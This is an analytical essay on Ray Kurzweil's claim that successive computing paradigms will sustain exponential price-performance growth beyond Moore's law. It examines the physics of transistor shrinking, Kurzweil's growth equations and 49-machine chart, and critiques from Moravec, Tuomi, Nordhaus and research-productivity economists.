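# Kurzweil's argument that new computing paradigms will outlast Moore's law

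## Moore's law, its expected end and Kurzweil's answer

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years. Engineers have warned since the 1970s that it must end, and a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, agrees that it will end, but argues that computing will keep getting cheaper exponentially. He reasons that integrated circuits are only the fifth technology to follow this trend and that a sixth will replace them. His forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence depend on this argument.

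### What Moore's law measures

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that holds a complete electronic circuit. Its most important components are transistors, switches with no moving parts in which a voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making chips to printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a thin silicon wafer in a gas-filled chamber, and the light sets off chemical reactions that deposit material or etch it away. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Nobody places components by hand, so a chip with a thousand components takes about as long to make as a chip with ten.

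Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that come out faulty, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50, estimated that it was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Brooks counts only four real data points on Moore's graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965.

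The projection held. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Because little waste remained, Moore expected at most another factor of four from that source. He lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, and growth did slow when that source ran out.

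People now call the slower rate Moore's law, a name Carver Mead gave it, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The museum also describes the forecast as self-fulfilling because chip makers came to treat it as a target.

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. The definition in Intel's *Press Kit* includes the condition "with minimal rise in cost", but the law sets no rate at which computers get faster or cheaper. For decades speed rose as well, because smaller transistors switch faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that twice as many transistors running twice as fast gave four times the computing power every two years. The familiar figure of 18 months comes from a separate claim about overall chip performance by David House, an Intel executive (LessWrong Wiki, *Moore's law*). Any of these trends can fail while another holds.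 The Belgian chip research centre imec warns in *Is Moore's law dead?* that making chips smaller no longer always makes them cheaper.

### Why shrinking has to stop

For most of its history, the industry kept up with Moore's law by flat scaling, which means shrinking transistors that all lie in one layer. Brooks calculates that to fit twice as many components into the same area, engineers must cut each component's length and width to 71 per cent of their previous values. Twenty-five such doublings give about 33.5 million times as many components, each about 5,800 times smaller in length and width.

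This arithmetic soon reaches a limit when applied to real dimensions. The lines on the first integrated circuits, in 1961, were about 25 micrometres wide. Twenty-five doublings by shrinking alone would bring them to about 4.3 nanometres (billionths of a metre). *Quantum Computing's Classical Problem, Classical Computing's Quantum Problem* (2013) uses as its yardstick the distance over which a silicon crystal repeats its pattern of atoms, 0.54 nanometres. A 4.3-nanometre line would be eight repeats across, and six more doublings would reduce it to one.

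Transistors stop working properly well before that. In the usual silicon design, electrons flow through a channel from a source to a drain, and a third electrode, the gate, switches the transistor off by raising an energy barrier in the channel. In quantum mechanics an electron has some chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Physicists call this tunnelling, and the chance rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. A simple estimate of the shortest usable channel requires only that the chance stay below one half:

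L ≈ (ln 2 / 2) × ħ / √(2mE)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m the effective mass of an electron moving along the channel, and E the lowest barrier that still works as a switch at room temperature, about 0.017 electronvolts. The formula gives 1.2 nanometres. Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020), in *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel*, show that this is too low because a working transistor has a voltage between source and drain, which tilts the barrier and leaves electrons a much shorter distance to tunnel through. Correcting for this roughly triples the minimum. In simulations they cite, almost none of the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor tunnels at a gate length of 12 nanometres. At 7 nanometres a significant part does, and at 5 the gate can no longer control the flow by raising the barrier. They think strained silicon may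 allow channels only slightly shorter than 5 nanometres.

Transistors in the "2 nm" generation still measure more than 10 nanometres, despite the name, according to Nanowerk's *Atomic simulations reveal how far transistors can shrink* (2026). A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, simulated transistors with channels made of a single layer of molybdenum disulfide. With the right metal contacts, the channels could be shortened to below 4 nanometres before electrons leaked through them. The limit on shrinking therefore depends partly on materials, and some room remains, but not much. Shrinking transistors from 10 nanometres to 4 in both length and width would fit about six times as many into the same area, which is fewer than three doublings.

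Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports continuing plans for new chip generations. The name "0.3nm", read as a length, would be shorter than one repeat of the silicon crystal. But Jonathan Koomey (2026), who has built a database of processors with colleagues at MIT, uses transistor counts up to 2025 in *What's next for computing?* to conclude that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". This evidence fits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden stop.

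### The argument

Kurzweil uses the word *paradigm* for one method of building computers, such as vacuum tubes, rather than in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense of a framework that a scientific community shares. He tracks price-performance across paradigms, measured as the calculations per second that a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys. He prefers this measure to transistor counts because it also reflects improvements in computer architecture.

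A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. It follows an S-curve if it grows slowly, then fast, and then levels off near a limit. Suppose that $1,000 buys 1 million calculations per second today and that this figure doubles every two years, reaching 32 million after ten years. The technology then nears a ceiling of 64 million, so the next figures are 48, 56 and 60 million. If a rival technology offers 64 million in year 12 and doubles every two years from then on, a buyer who always picks the best value sees no break in the doubling. In year 20 the buyer gets 1,024 million, compared with 63 million from the old technology. This smooth growth depends on the rival being ready in year 12. If it had arrived at 64 million in year 20 instead, the buyer would have seen barely any improvement for almost a decade.

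With these terms, Kurzweil's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each method of building computers follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limit.
2. Four methods have already given way to a successor.
3. Price-performance kept rising exponentially throughout.
4. Therefore price-performance will keep rising exponentially after flat scaling reaches its limit, because a sixth method will take over.

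Kurzweil's conclusion is a forecast, and it does not follow logically from his premises, which concern only the record so far. The fifth handover to a new paradigm could fail or come ten years late even though the first four succeeded. To support the forecast, Kurzweil appeals to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the products of an evolutionary process, including technology, improve at least exponentially. He attributes this to feedback, since people use each generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. He backs the law with a simple mathematical model and a chart of 49 machines, in which he finds double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

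Kurzweil's argument assumes that Moore's law will end, so a slowdown in the growth of transistor counts is not evidence against the argument. The relevant evidence is price-performance during and after the slowdown. If the price of a calculation stopped falling, a few more doublings of transistor counts would not support the argument.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be "just a few atoms in width". That date was too early, as transistors have continued to shrink since then, though with difficulty. A length of 10 nanometres spans more than eighteen repeats of the silicon crystal.

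### The five paradigms

*Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists the five technologies in order. Most of the machines below are examples from his 2001 essay.

| Paradigm | How it works | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | Electric current drives mechanical counters | The tabulating machines of the 1890 United States census |
| Relay | An electromagnet opens and closes a metal contact | Robinson, a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
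| Vacuum tube | A voltage controls a current through an evacuated glass tube | UNIVAC, with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952 |
| Discrete transistor | A piece of semiconductor does the switching; workers wire up each transistor separately | The IBM 7090, which NASA used for its first crewed flights |
| Integrated circuit | Many transistors share one piece of silicon | The Apollo guidance computer |

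Kurzweil mistakenly writes that Robinson cracked the Enigma code. British codebreakers built it to attack a different German cipher, the Lorenz teleprinter cipher. The Apollo computer is Brooks's example, which he identifies as the first computer made from integrated circuits. Its first version contained 4,100 chips with one logic gate each, so the fifth paradigm began with very simple chips.

Kurzweil uses the vacuum tube as an example of a method that levels off. According to his account in *The Singularity*, engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then a different kind of device replaced them. He expects flat chips to level off and be replaced too. He names three-dimensional computing as the sixth paradigm, with the human brain as his model.

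### How the argument developed

Much of the material is older than Kurzweil's version. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compiled figures on the cost of computing for his book *Mind Children* (1988). His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997, and described the passage from mechanical calculators through tubes and transistors to chips. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips approached 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles saying that progress would soon end. It sped up instead, and Moravec observed that the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. This happened within a single paradigm, so it is evidence of how long chip makers can postpone a limit, not of one technology replacing another. Moravec expected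 the replacement to come from "new contenders, waiting on lab benches", among them switches made of single molecules.

Kurzweil's contribution was to number the technologies and treat their succession as an instance of a general law. He did so in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and at greater length in the 2001 essay. The best-known version of the argument is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he credits Moravec's data in the source note to the chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. He returned to the subject in a 2013 reply to a reader.

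Kurzweil's latest full statement of the argument is *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), which again treats Moore's law as one instance of a trend that began long before transistors and will continue after they reach their physical limits. He now summarizes his law of accelerating returns more modestly. In 2001 he applied it to any evolutionary process, from the first cells onwards. In the introduction to the 2024 book he states it for "information technologies like computing", which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

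Kurzweil's dates for human-level machines depend on this argument. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, some years after transistors on flat chips would have stopped shrinking. Both that date and his forecast that a machine will converse in text indistinguishably from a person by 2029 assume cheap hardware, which would have had no obvious source without a successor to flat chips.

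Critics reply that Kurzweil drew up the sequence of five technologies in hindsight. They add that nobody can disprove a claim if its defender can always name another successor.

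## The theory: why one computing technology should replace another on time

Kurzweil expects a successor to flat chips to be ready on time, and he supports this with a small mathematical model and a verbal account of how one paradigm gives way to the next. He gives the verbal account most fully in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short statement for the website Edge.

### From one paradigm to the next

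In Kurzweil's account, each computing paradigm follows an S-curve. He treats the slow start and the rapid growth after it as parts of the same exponential, which looks slow at first only because the numbers are small. When the paradigm matures, growth falls below the exponential, and he expects the search for a replacement to intensify.

Kurzweil writes that "pressure builds" as improvement in a computing method levels off, and that research money moves to the next method. His example is investment in three-dimensional molecular computing, which he saw under way at least ten years before flat chips would reach their limit. An economic reason for this would be that each further dollar spent on the old method buys less improvement, which makes a dollar spent on an unproven one look more attractive.

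Firms may not invest in a new technology early enough to replace the old one on time. Suppose a new kind of device takes 15 years to get from the laboratory to the market, and the old technology slows visibly only five years before it stops improving. Firms that wait for the slowdown will be ten years late. For a smooth transition, they must start while the old technology is still doing well, and the shape of an S-curve doesn't ensure that they will. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports a related objection by Hamacher that models of this type ignore competition, coordination problems and the allocation of resources.

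Kurzweil observes that by the time a paradigm nears its limit, its successor is usually already in use in a niche market. Around 1960, when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. In a niche, manufacturers can sell a device for some special advantage, such as small size, and gain experience with it before it can compete on price-performance. This makes timely replacement more likely. But some devices never leave their niche, so an observer cannot infer from a successor's presence in one when it will be ready for general use.

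Better computers also help engineers build the next generation faster, and this feedback is central to the law of accelerating returns. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were using workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design, and factories had automated most of the production. But the same design software also helps engineers keep improving flat chips, which raises the standard a successor has to meet, so the feedback does not favour new methods over old ones.

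Finally, Kurzweil has to explain why the process as a whole does not run out of resources. Rabbits that reach a new habitat multiply exponentially only until they run short of food and space. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". The first is order, his term for information that fits a purpose, which accumulates as each stage supplies tools for the next. The second is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology these come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

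Both of his resources are sources of ideas. An unlimited supply of ideas for new switches does not ensure that any of them will be cheaper than silicon, since that depends on physics and on manufacturing costs. Knowledge may have a ceiling too. Sandberg describes the possibility that nature contains only a finite number of useful facts, which get harder to find as people discover more of them. The growth of knowledge X would then follow the logistic equation

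dX/dt = r·(K − X)·X

where K is everything there is to know and r sets the pace. This equation produces an S-curve for knowledge as a whole, and no change of paradigm would get round it. Kurzweil's reply would have to be that K is so large that the levelling off lies far in the future. That may be true, but he does not derive it from the mechanism.

### How a chain of S-curves makes an exponential

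The idea that rapid growth can consist of a series of S-curves is older than Kurzweil's essay. Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallee argued in 1975 that growth in fields such as power, manufacturing and typesetting had been faster than exponential and consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. They expected this growth to end eventually, either in a soft form of regulation or in a catastrophe.

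Suppose that each method of computing improves price-performance 1,000-fold, or almost exactly ten doublings, before it levels off. If a successor takes over every 20 years, price-performance doubles every two years on average and grows by a factor of 10¹⁵, a million billion, over a century. If a successor takes over every 40 years, the average doubling time is four years and the century's growth is a factor of about 32 million, even though each technology improves just as much.

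Regular spacing makes these chains exponential. If each method lasted twice as long as the one before, the first three would last 20, 40 and 80 years. A billion-fold improvement would then take 140 years instead of 60, and the average doubling time would keep getting longer. If each method instead lasted half as long as the one before (20, 10, 5 years and so on), an unlimited number of methods would fit into 40 years and price-performance would go to infinity. The S-curve of each method is therefore compatible with a slowdown, steady exponential growth or an explosion, depending on when the successors arrive.

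Real methods also differ in how much they improve before they level off. A method that lasts 60 years and delivers 30 doublings keeps up the same two-year rate as three successive methods that each last 20 years and deliver ten. So the length of time that integrated circuits have been in use does not count against Kurzweil's argument. For the chain to keep a steady rate, each method's total gain must stay in proportion to the time before its successor takes over. For growth to accelerate, as he believes it does, the gains must become larger or the waits shorter.

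The argument therefore depends on when successors arrive. In his verbal account, Kurzweil describes forces that would make people look for a successor and help them find it, but he does not show that these forces would produce one every 20 years, or at any other regular interval.

### The equations of 2001

Kurzweil's mathematical model might have supplied the missing interval. It has three variables at first. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

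V = C₁·W

dW/dt = C₂·V

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the amount of new knowledge gained each year proportional to computing power, because better computers help people to design the next ones. Substituting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W

so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀·e^(C₁C₂t), and V grows in step with it. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by C₁C₂. A product of 0.35 per year, for example, gives a doubling about every two years.

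Kurzweil found faster growth than this in his data. By his reckoning the price-performance of computers doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for the change he added a fourth variable, N, for the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that N grows exponentially at its own rate:

N = C₃·e^(C₄t)

dW/dt = C₂·N·V

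The growth rate of knowledge is now C₁·C₂·N. Since N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = A·exp[(C₁C₂C₃/C₄)·e^(C₄t)]

where A is a constant and exp[x] means e raised to the power x.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives a different formula, in which the growing part is (C₃^(C₆·t))^(C₇·t). He describes this as a double exponential, but raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals C₃^(C₆·C₇·t²). Its exponent grows only as the square of time. With a base of 2 and the other constants set to 1, the exponent at t = 10 is 100, whereas in the double exponential 2^(2^t) it is 1,024. The growth rate of the printed formula rises linearly. The formula would solve his equations if spending on computing rose by the same amount every year, but he assumes that spending rises by the same percentage.

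Sandberg repeats the slip, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and calling it double exponential. Kurzweil printed the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The error did not affect his forecasts, because he did not calculate them from the printed solution.

### The curve behind the dates

The forecasts come from a separate formula that Kurzweil fitted to the data on his 49 machines:

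calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent within an exponent, so this is a true double exponential. The doubling times below come from the curve's slope in each year.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
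| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that value late in 2023, the date he gave for when $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain. It also matches his date of 2049 for when $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

In the rows from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts a cheaper kind of calculation, which he thinks would be enough to imitate the connections between neurons. He estimates that it costs no more than a hundredth as much as a conventional calculation, and he equates the difference with about six years of progress. Any comparison of the last row with the price of ordinary processors has to allow for this.

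The fitted curve has the form that the model predicts. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to N, the resources that go into computing. In the fitted curve, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year, so if the model explained the curve, spending on computing would have to grow at the same slow rate. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Projecting back at 1.2 per cent a year gives roughly $280 billion in 1900, when the machines on his chart were census tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far faster. Either each dollar's worth of computing yielded much less new knowledge over time, which contradicts the assumption that C₁ and C₂ are constant, or something else produced the curve.

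The curve is also hard to reconcile with another of Kurzweil's claims. He writes that the rate of paradigm shifts in technology as a whole doubles every decade, which amounts to a thousand-fold increase in a century. If new methods of computing had arrived at that pace while the overall growth rate rose only 3.4-fold, each would have contributed about a three-hundredth as many doublings at the end of the century as at the beginning. If a method in 1900 produced ten doublings, its counterpart in 2000 would have produced an improvement of about 2 per cent, too little to count as a new paradigm. The general claim about paradigm shifts therefore cannot be used to predict the interval between one computing technology and the next.

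### What the model leaves out

No term in any of these equations stands for a paradigm, its limit or its successor. Knowledge and computing power rise smoothly together, and no paradigm ever levels off. Kurzweil notes that his curve matches the data through all five paradigms, but the equations would be the same however many paradigms there had been. They describe uninterrupted growth, but the dispute is about whether growth will continue without interruption. To represent Kurzweil's verbal account, the model would need a limit for each paradigm and a rule for when the next one arrives.

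Sandberg reviews a model of city growth that does include something like this. Large cities in the model produce more wealth per person than small ones, so they grow faster and faster until they run short of some resource. They then collapse unless an innovation lifts the limit. The time available before the next innovation is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the size of the city at the start of the cycle and β measures how steeply output rises with size. If β is 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long to find its next innovation. Growth continues only if strong enough innovations keep arriving on this shrinking schedule, and the equations do not show that they will.

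Sandberg also asks why N grows at a fixed rate. Kurzweil claims in his verbal account that people put more resources into computing because it has become more cost-effective, so N should depend on V, but in his equations N depends only on the date. If N rises at all with knowledge, growth stops following a double exponential and reaches infinity at a definite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

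Moravec addressed the same problem in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), but started from a different link between knowledge (W) and computing power (V), V = exp(W). He reasoned that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so each addition to knowledge raises computing power by a constant percentage. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and computing power grows as e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law without any help from computers. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V and computing power reaches infinity in a finite time.

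Kurzweil mentions the same multiplying effect as a reason for calling his own assumption, V = C₁·W, conservative. Moravec thought V = exp(W) too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions and found that the singularity remained in each until he reached V = W, where the result was an exponential. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he put the result in a more general form. If knowledge starts at 1 and grows as dW/dt = W^φ, its course depends on the exponent φ:

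- With φ = 0.5, knowledge reaches 36 at t = 10.
- With φ = 1, it grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000.
- With φ = 1.1, it is infinite at t = 10.

Kurzweil's first model is the case φ = 1, the only value that gives exponential growth. All three cases include feedback, so feedback alone does not imply exponential growth. Kurzweil also needs evidence that the true value of φ is close to 1.

Kurzweil rules out the faster cases because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. In the 2005 appendix he also derives a double exponential a second way, by adding a term for the value of networks. He assumes that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, which gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W. This version does not include rising expenditure. Because two different causes can produce the same shape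 of curve, a good fit to the price data cannot show which of them, if either, was responsible.

### How much research each doubling takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested an assumption very close to Kurzweil's, that a constant number of researchers can keep up constant exponential growth. Moore's law was their main example. They calculated an "effective number of researchers" by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, since research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

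Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years. Each effective researcher's contribution to that growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18. If it had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks.

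The fall is 8-fold on the narrowest measure of the whole industry's research spending and 26-fold on the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that missing some of the early research would overstate the fall, and they tried to prevent this by including firms that have since disappeared.

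They express the result in an equation that allows a direct comparison with Kurzweil's model:

(dA/dt)/A = α·A^(−β)·S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is zero, constant effort gives constant percentage growth. Kurzweil assumes this, with N in place of S. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for Moore's law, so each doubling of the transistor count takes about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. The estimate already includes whatever help engineers got from better computers, so better tools did not fully offset the growing difficulty of the work in this period.

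A β of 0.2 sounds like a small correction, but it removes the double exponential. Multiplying both sides of the equation by β·A^β gives

d(A^β)/dt = α·β·S

If research effort grows exponentially at rate n, A^β eventually grows at rate n too, so A grows at rate n/β, with a constant doubling time. The figures for Moore's law fit this well. Effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, which with a β of 0.2 gives growth of 35 per cent a year. If β is positive, however small, any acceleration dies out, so growth can keep accelerating under exponentially rising expenditure only if β is zero or less.

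The result is less damaging to the weaker claim that computing improves exponentially. Chips came much closer to Kurzweil's assumption than the American economy as a whole, for which Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4. Exponential progress continued for more than forty years, but it required the industry to double its research effort every decade. The same equation implies that if that effort stopped growing, the technology's percentage growth would fall towards zero.

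Kurzweil has a good reply to this evidence. All of it comes from one paradigm, and one would expect effort to rise as a paradigm matures. A successor would start a new S-curve, on which progress might again take less effort. Bloom and colleagues consider the same possibility for the economy, where new products might make up for diminishing returns on old ones. They find that research productivity in the United States as a whole fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s. They concede that research productivity could be constant in the creation of new products if all the growth in research had gone into improving old ones, but they think this unlikely.

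Later work has challenged their broader conclusion. In *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang used census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the marginal return to research had roughly doubled since the 1970s. They suggest that firms have become better at finding useful ideas but that rivals now make those ideas obsolete sooner. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tracked American firms' patents over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for fell.

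Neither result shows that Kurzweil's assumption holds for chips. A firm's return on research does not measure the effort needed to double the number of transistors, and a patent can cover a small advance. Ando and colleagues accept in their conclusion that narrow technical fields can be "fished out", citing the slowing growth of transistor counts as designs approach physical limits. If the pattern they describe holds in computing, it supports Kurzweil's argument in another way, because research could remain productive overall while particular methods reach their limits.

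Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects, more basically, that constant percentage growth is the wrong standard. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the chip density of 1970 is a vastly larger step than the first doubling, so needing more people for it is unsurprising. This is a fair point about researchers' productivity, since each researcher now adds far more transistors to a chip than a predecessor did in 1971. But Kurzweil forecasts percentage growth. His model requires the absolute steps to grow in proportion to the level already reached, and with a β of 0.2 they grow only as the 0.8 power of that level unless research effort also rises.

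These studies don't test the change from one paradigm to another. Bloom and colleagues start their series for chips in 1971, when integrated circuits were already in use, and none of the studies compares the cost of developing a new kind of switch with the cost of improving an old one. The studies' data also come from a period when people did most of the research. Moravec's faster equations apply when computers do the research, and the β of 0.2 might no longer hold then.

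## The price record: forty-nine machines in five groups

Kurzweil's historical evidence is the chart of 49 "famous calculators and computers" from the twentieth century. He plotted each machine's price-performance, in calculations per second per $1,000, on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points rise by more than thirteen powers of ten along a line that bends upwards, which he takes as evidence that the doubling time has been shrinking.

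Kurzweil had described the same history differently a few years earlier. *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil 2001), the text of a 1995 talk, gave a doubling time of 18 months back to the 1890 census and called the result "an essentially straight line". Doubling every 18 months from 1900 to 1995 would have multiplied price-performance by about 10¹⁹, roughly 750,000 times the increase of about 1.5 × 10¹³ given by the curve he later fitted to the 49 machines.

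The later description fits his data better. In *Progress in computational power*, Yee replotted the figures from Kurzweil's 1999 book, adding one newer machine, and found that no straight line would fit them. But an upward bend could come from growth that speeds up smoothly for a century or from a long period of slow growth followed by a long period of fast growth.

### Which machines, and at what price

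Kurzweil chose machines for their fame, and the source note to the 2005 version of the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, lists mostly chronologies of computer history. People who compile chronologies record firsts and successes and tend to leave out machines that offered poor value and soon disappeared.

Famous machines are not always good value either. The economist William Nordhaus built a much larger series, with 253 devices. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, with a Dell personal computer of 2004. Each unit of speed cost about 34 times as much on the supercomputer. Two years of progress at the prevailing rate explain a factor of about 3.4, so the supercomputer was still about ten times worse value.

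A tenfold difference in value between machines has little effect on the growth rate measured over a century in which price-performance rose more than ten-trillion-fold, but it can greatly distort the rate measured over ten years. Suppose price-performance really grows 32-fold in a decade, doubling every two years. If the machine at the start of the decade is good value and the one at the end is ten times worse value than its rivals, the chart will show a doubling time of six years. If the poor-value machine comes first, the doubling time will appear to be 1.2 years. With 49 machines spread over a century, the chart has only about five per decade to average out such differences.

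The comparison also depends on which price is used. Nobody could buy $1,000 worth of a computer that cost millions, so for large machines the figure is only a ratio. Dividing by the purchase price also ignores the cost of running the machine. Nordhaus instead estimates the cost of using a machine for an hour. He charges 10 per cent a year for interest and 10 per cent for depreciation, spreads this over 2,000 hours of use and adds operating costs. For many computers, operating costs were a substantial share of the total.

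### Machines built for one task

The first machines in Kurzweil's sequence are the tabulators that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 census. They could only count, not subtract, multiply or divide. A tabulator counted people in chosen categories by moving a counter forward one step at a time. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one card every two seconds, much faster than any other method of the time. Any single figure for its calculations per second therefore depends on which kind of calculation is measured.

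Nordhaus faces the same difficulty. For early machines that could not multiply, he assumes that the operator multiplied by repeated addition. For later machines he uses measures that combine several operations, and then benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of real programs. Joining these measures could produce a spurious trend, so he tested the result on a personal computer. The computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By a simple formula based on arithmetic and memory, it was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper. His joined-up index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, which agrees to within about 15 per cent.

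He also thinks that his index understates progress because the mix of tasks has changed. Modern computers do things that a tabulator could not do at any price, so the price of computing has fallen even faster when measured by today's tasks. The same applies to Kurzweil's chart, so the long-run improvement does not come from rating single-purpose devices alongside general computers.

Kurzweil wrongly links Robinson, his example of a relay computer, to Enigma, and he also gets its date and components wrong. In his talk, he says that Alan Turing and his colleagues built Robinson from telephone relays in 1940. It went into service in 1943 and combined relays with vacuum tubes. Its electronic successor, Colossus, followed within a year. British codebreakers used the bombes, which Turing helped to design, against Enigma.

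Moving one machine by three years makes little difference to a century-long trend, but the correction weakens Robinson as an example of a separate relay paradigm. Kurzweil also says that Robinson took about three tenths of a second to add two numbers and that Colossus was 1,500 times faster. Both machines compared streams of characters and counted matches, so addition time is a poor measure of how well they worked. Neither was ever for sale, so there is no market price to divide their speed by.

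### Tuomi's objections

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, disputed several of the chart's entries, and Kurzweil replied in 2003. Tuomi pointed out, for example, that Kurzweil had placed the Analytical Engine about half a century too late. Charles Babbage designed this mechanical computer in the 1830s.

Tuomi is right about this, and the date affects the slope of the early curve. A thousandfold rise in price-performance between the Engine and 1940 would mean a doubling every four years if the Engine is dated to 1900, but only every nine years if it is dated to 1850. There is also a case for leaving the machine out altogether. As Nordhaus notes, nobody built it in Babbage's lifetime, so both its speed and its price are guesses. It was also purely mechanical, so it belongs to none of the five paradigms.

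Tuomi also questioned the price of the IBM 7090, the transistor computer that NASA used. Kurzweil put it at $3 million, while the historian Paul Ceruzzi gives $1.6 to $2 million. This objection is weaker because IBM sold a typical 7090 system for about $2.9 million, so the two figures probably describe different configurations. Even if Ceruzzi's figure is more accurate, it raises the machine's price-performance by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, less than one doubling.

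More generally, Tuomi doubted whether the price of computing had followed an exponential trend at all. Tuomi had argued in an earlier paper, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, that Moore's law "never was valid", and that it became popular partly because people could interpret it flexibly and choose the data that supported it. The economist Arnold Kling, summarizing that paper's evidence in *The Pessimist*, wrote that the data tend to show a doubling time "perhaps closer to three years" than to 18 months. Kling thought this difference very significant for long-term forecasts such as Kurzweil's. Over 25 years, doubling every three years gives growth of about 320-fold, while doubling every 18 months gives about 100,000-fold.

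In his reply, Kurzweil correctly identified an error in one of Tuomi's doubling times. He was also right on the larger question, since a quantity that doubles every three years is still growing exponentially. Part of the disagreement about the rate comes from using different prices. Between 1969 and 2004 the American government's price index for computers fell by about 23 per cent a year relative to prices in general, halving every three years. Nordhaus finds that the price of computing power fell by about 51 per cent a year over nearly the same period, halving every 1.4 years. The government index covers the whole computer. In late 2005 an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the price of the other parts was falling more slowly.

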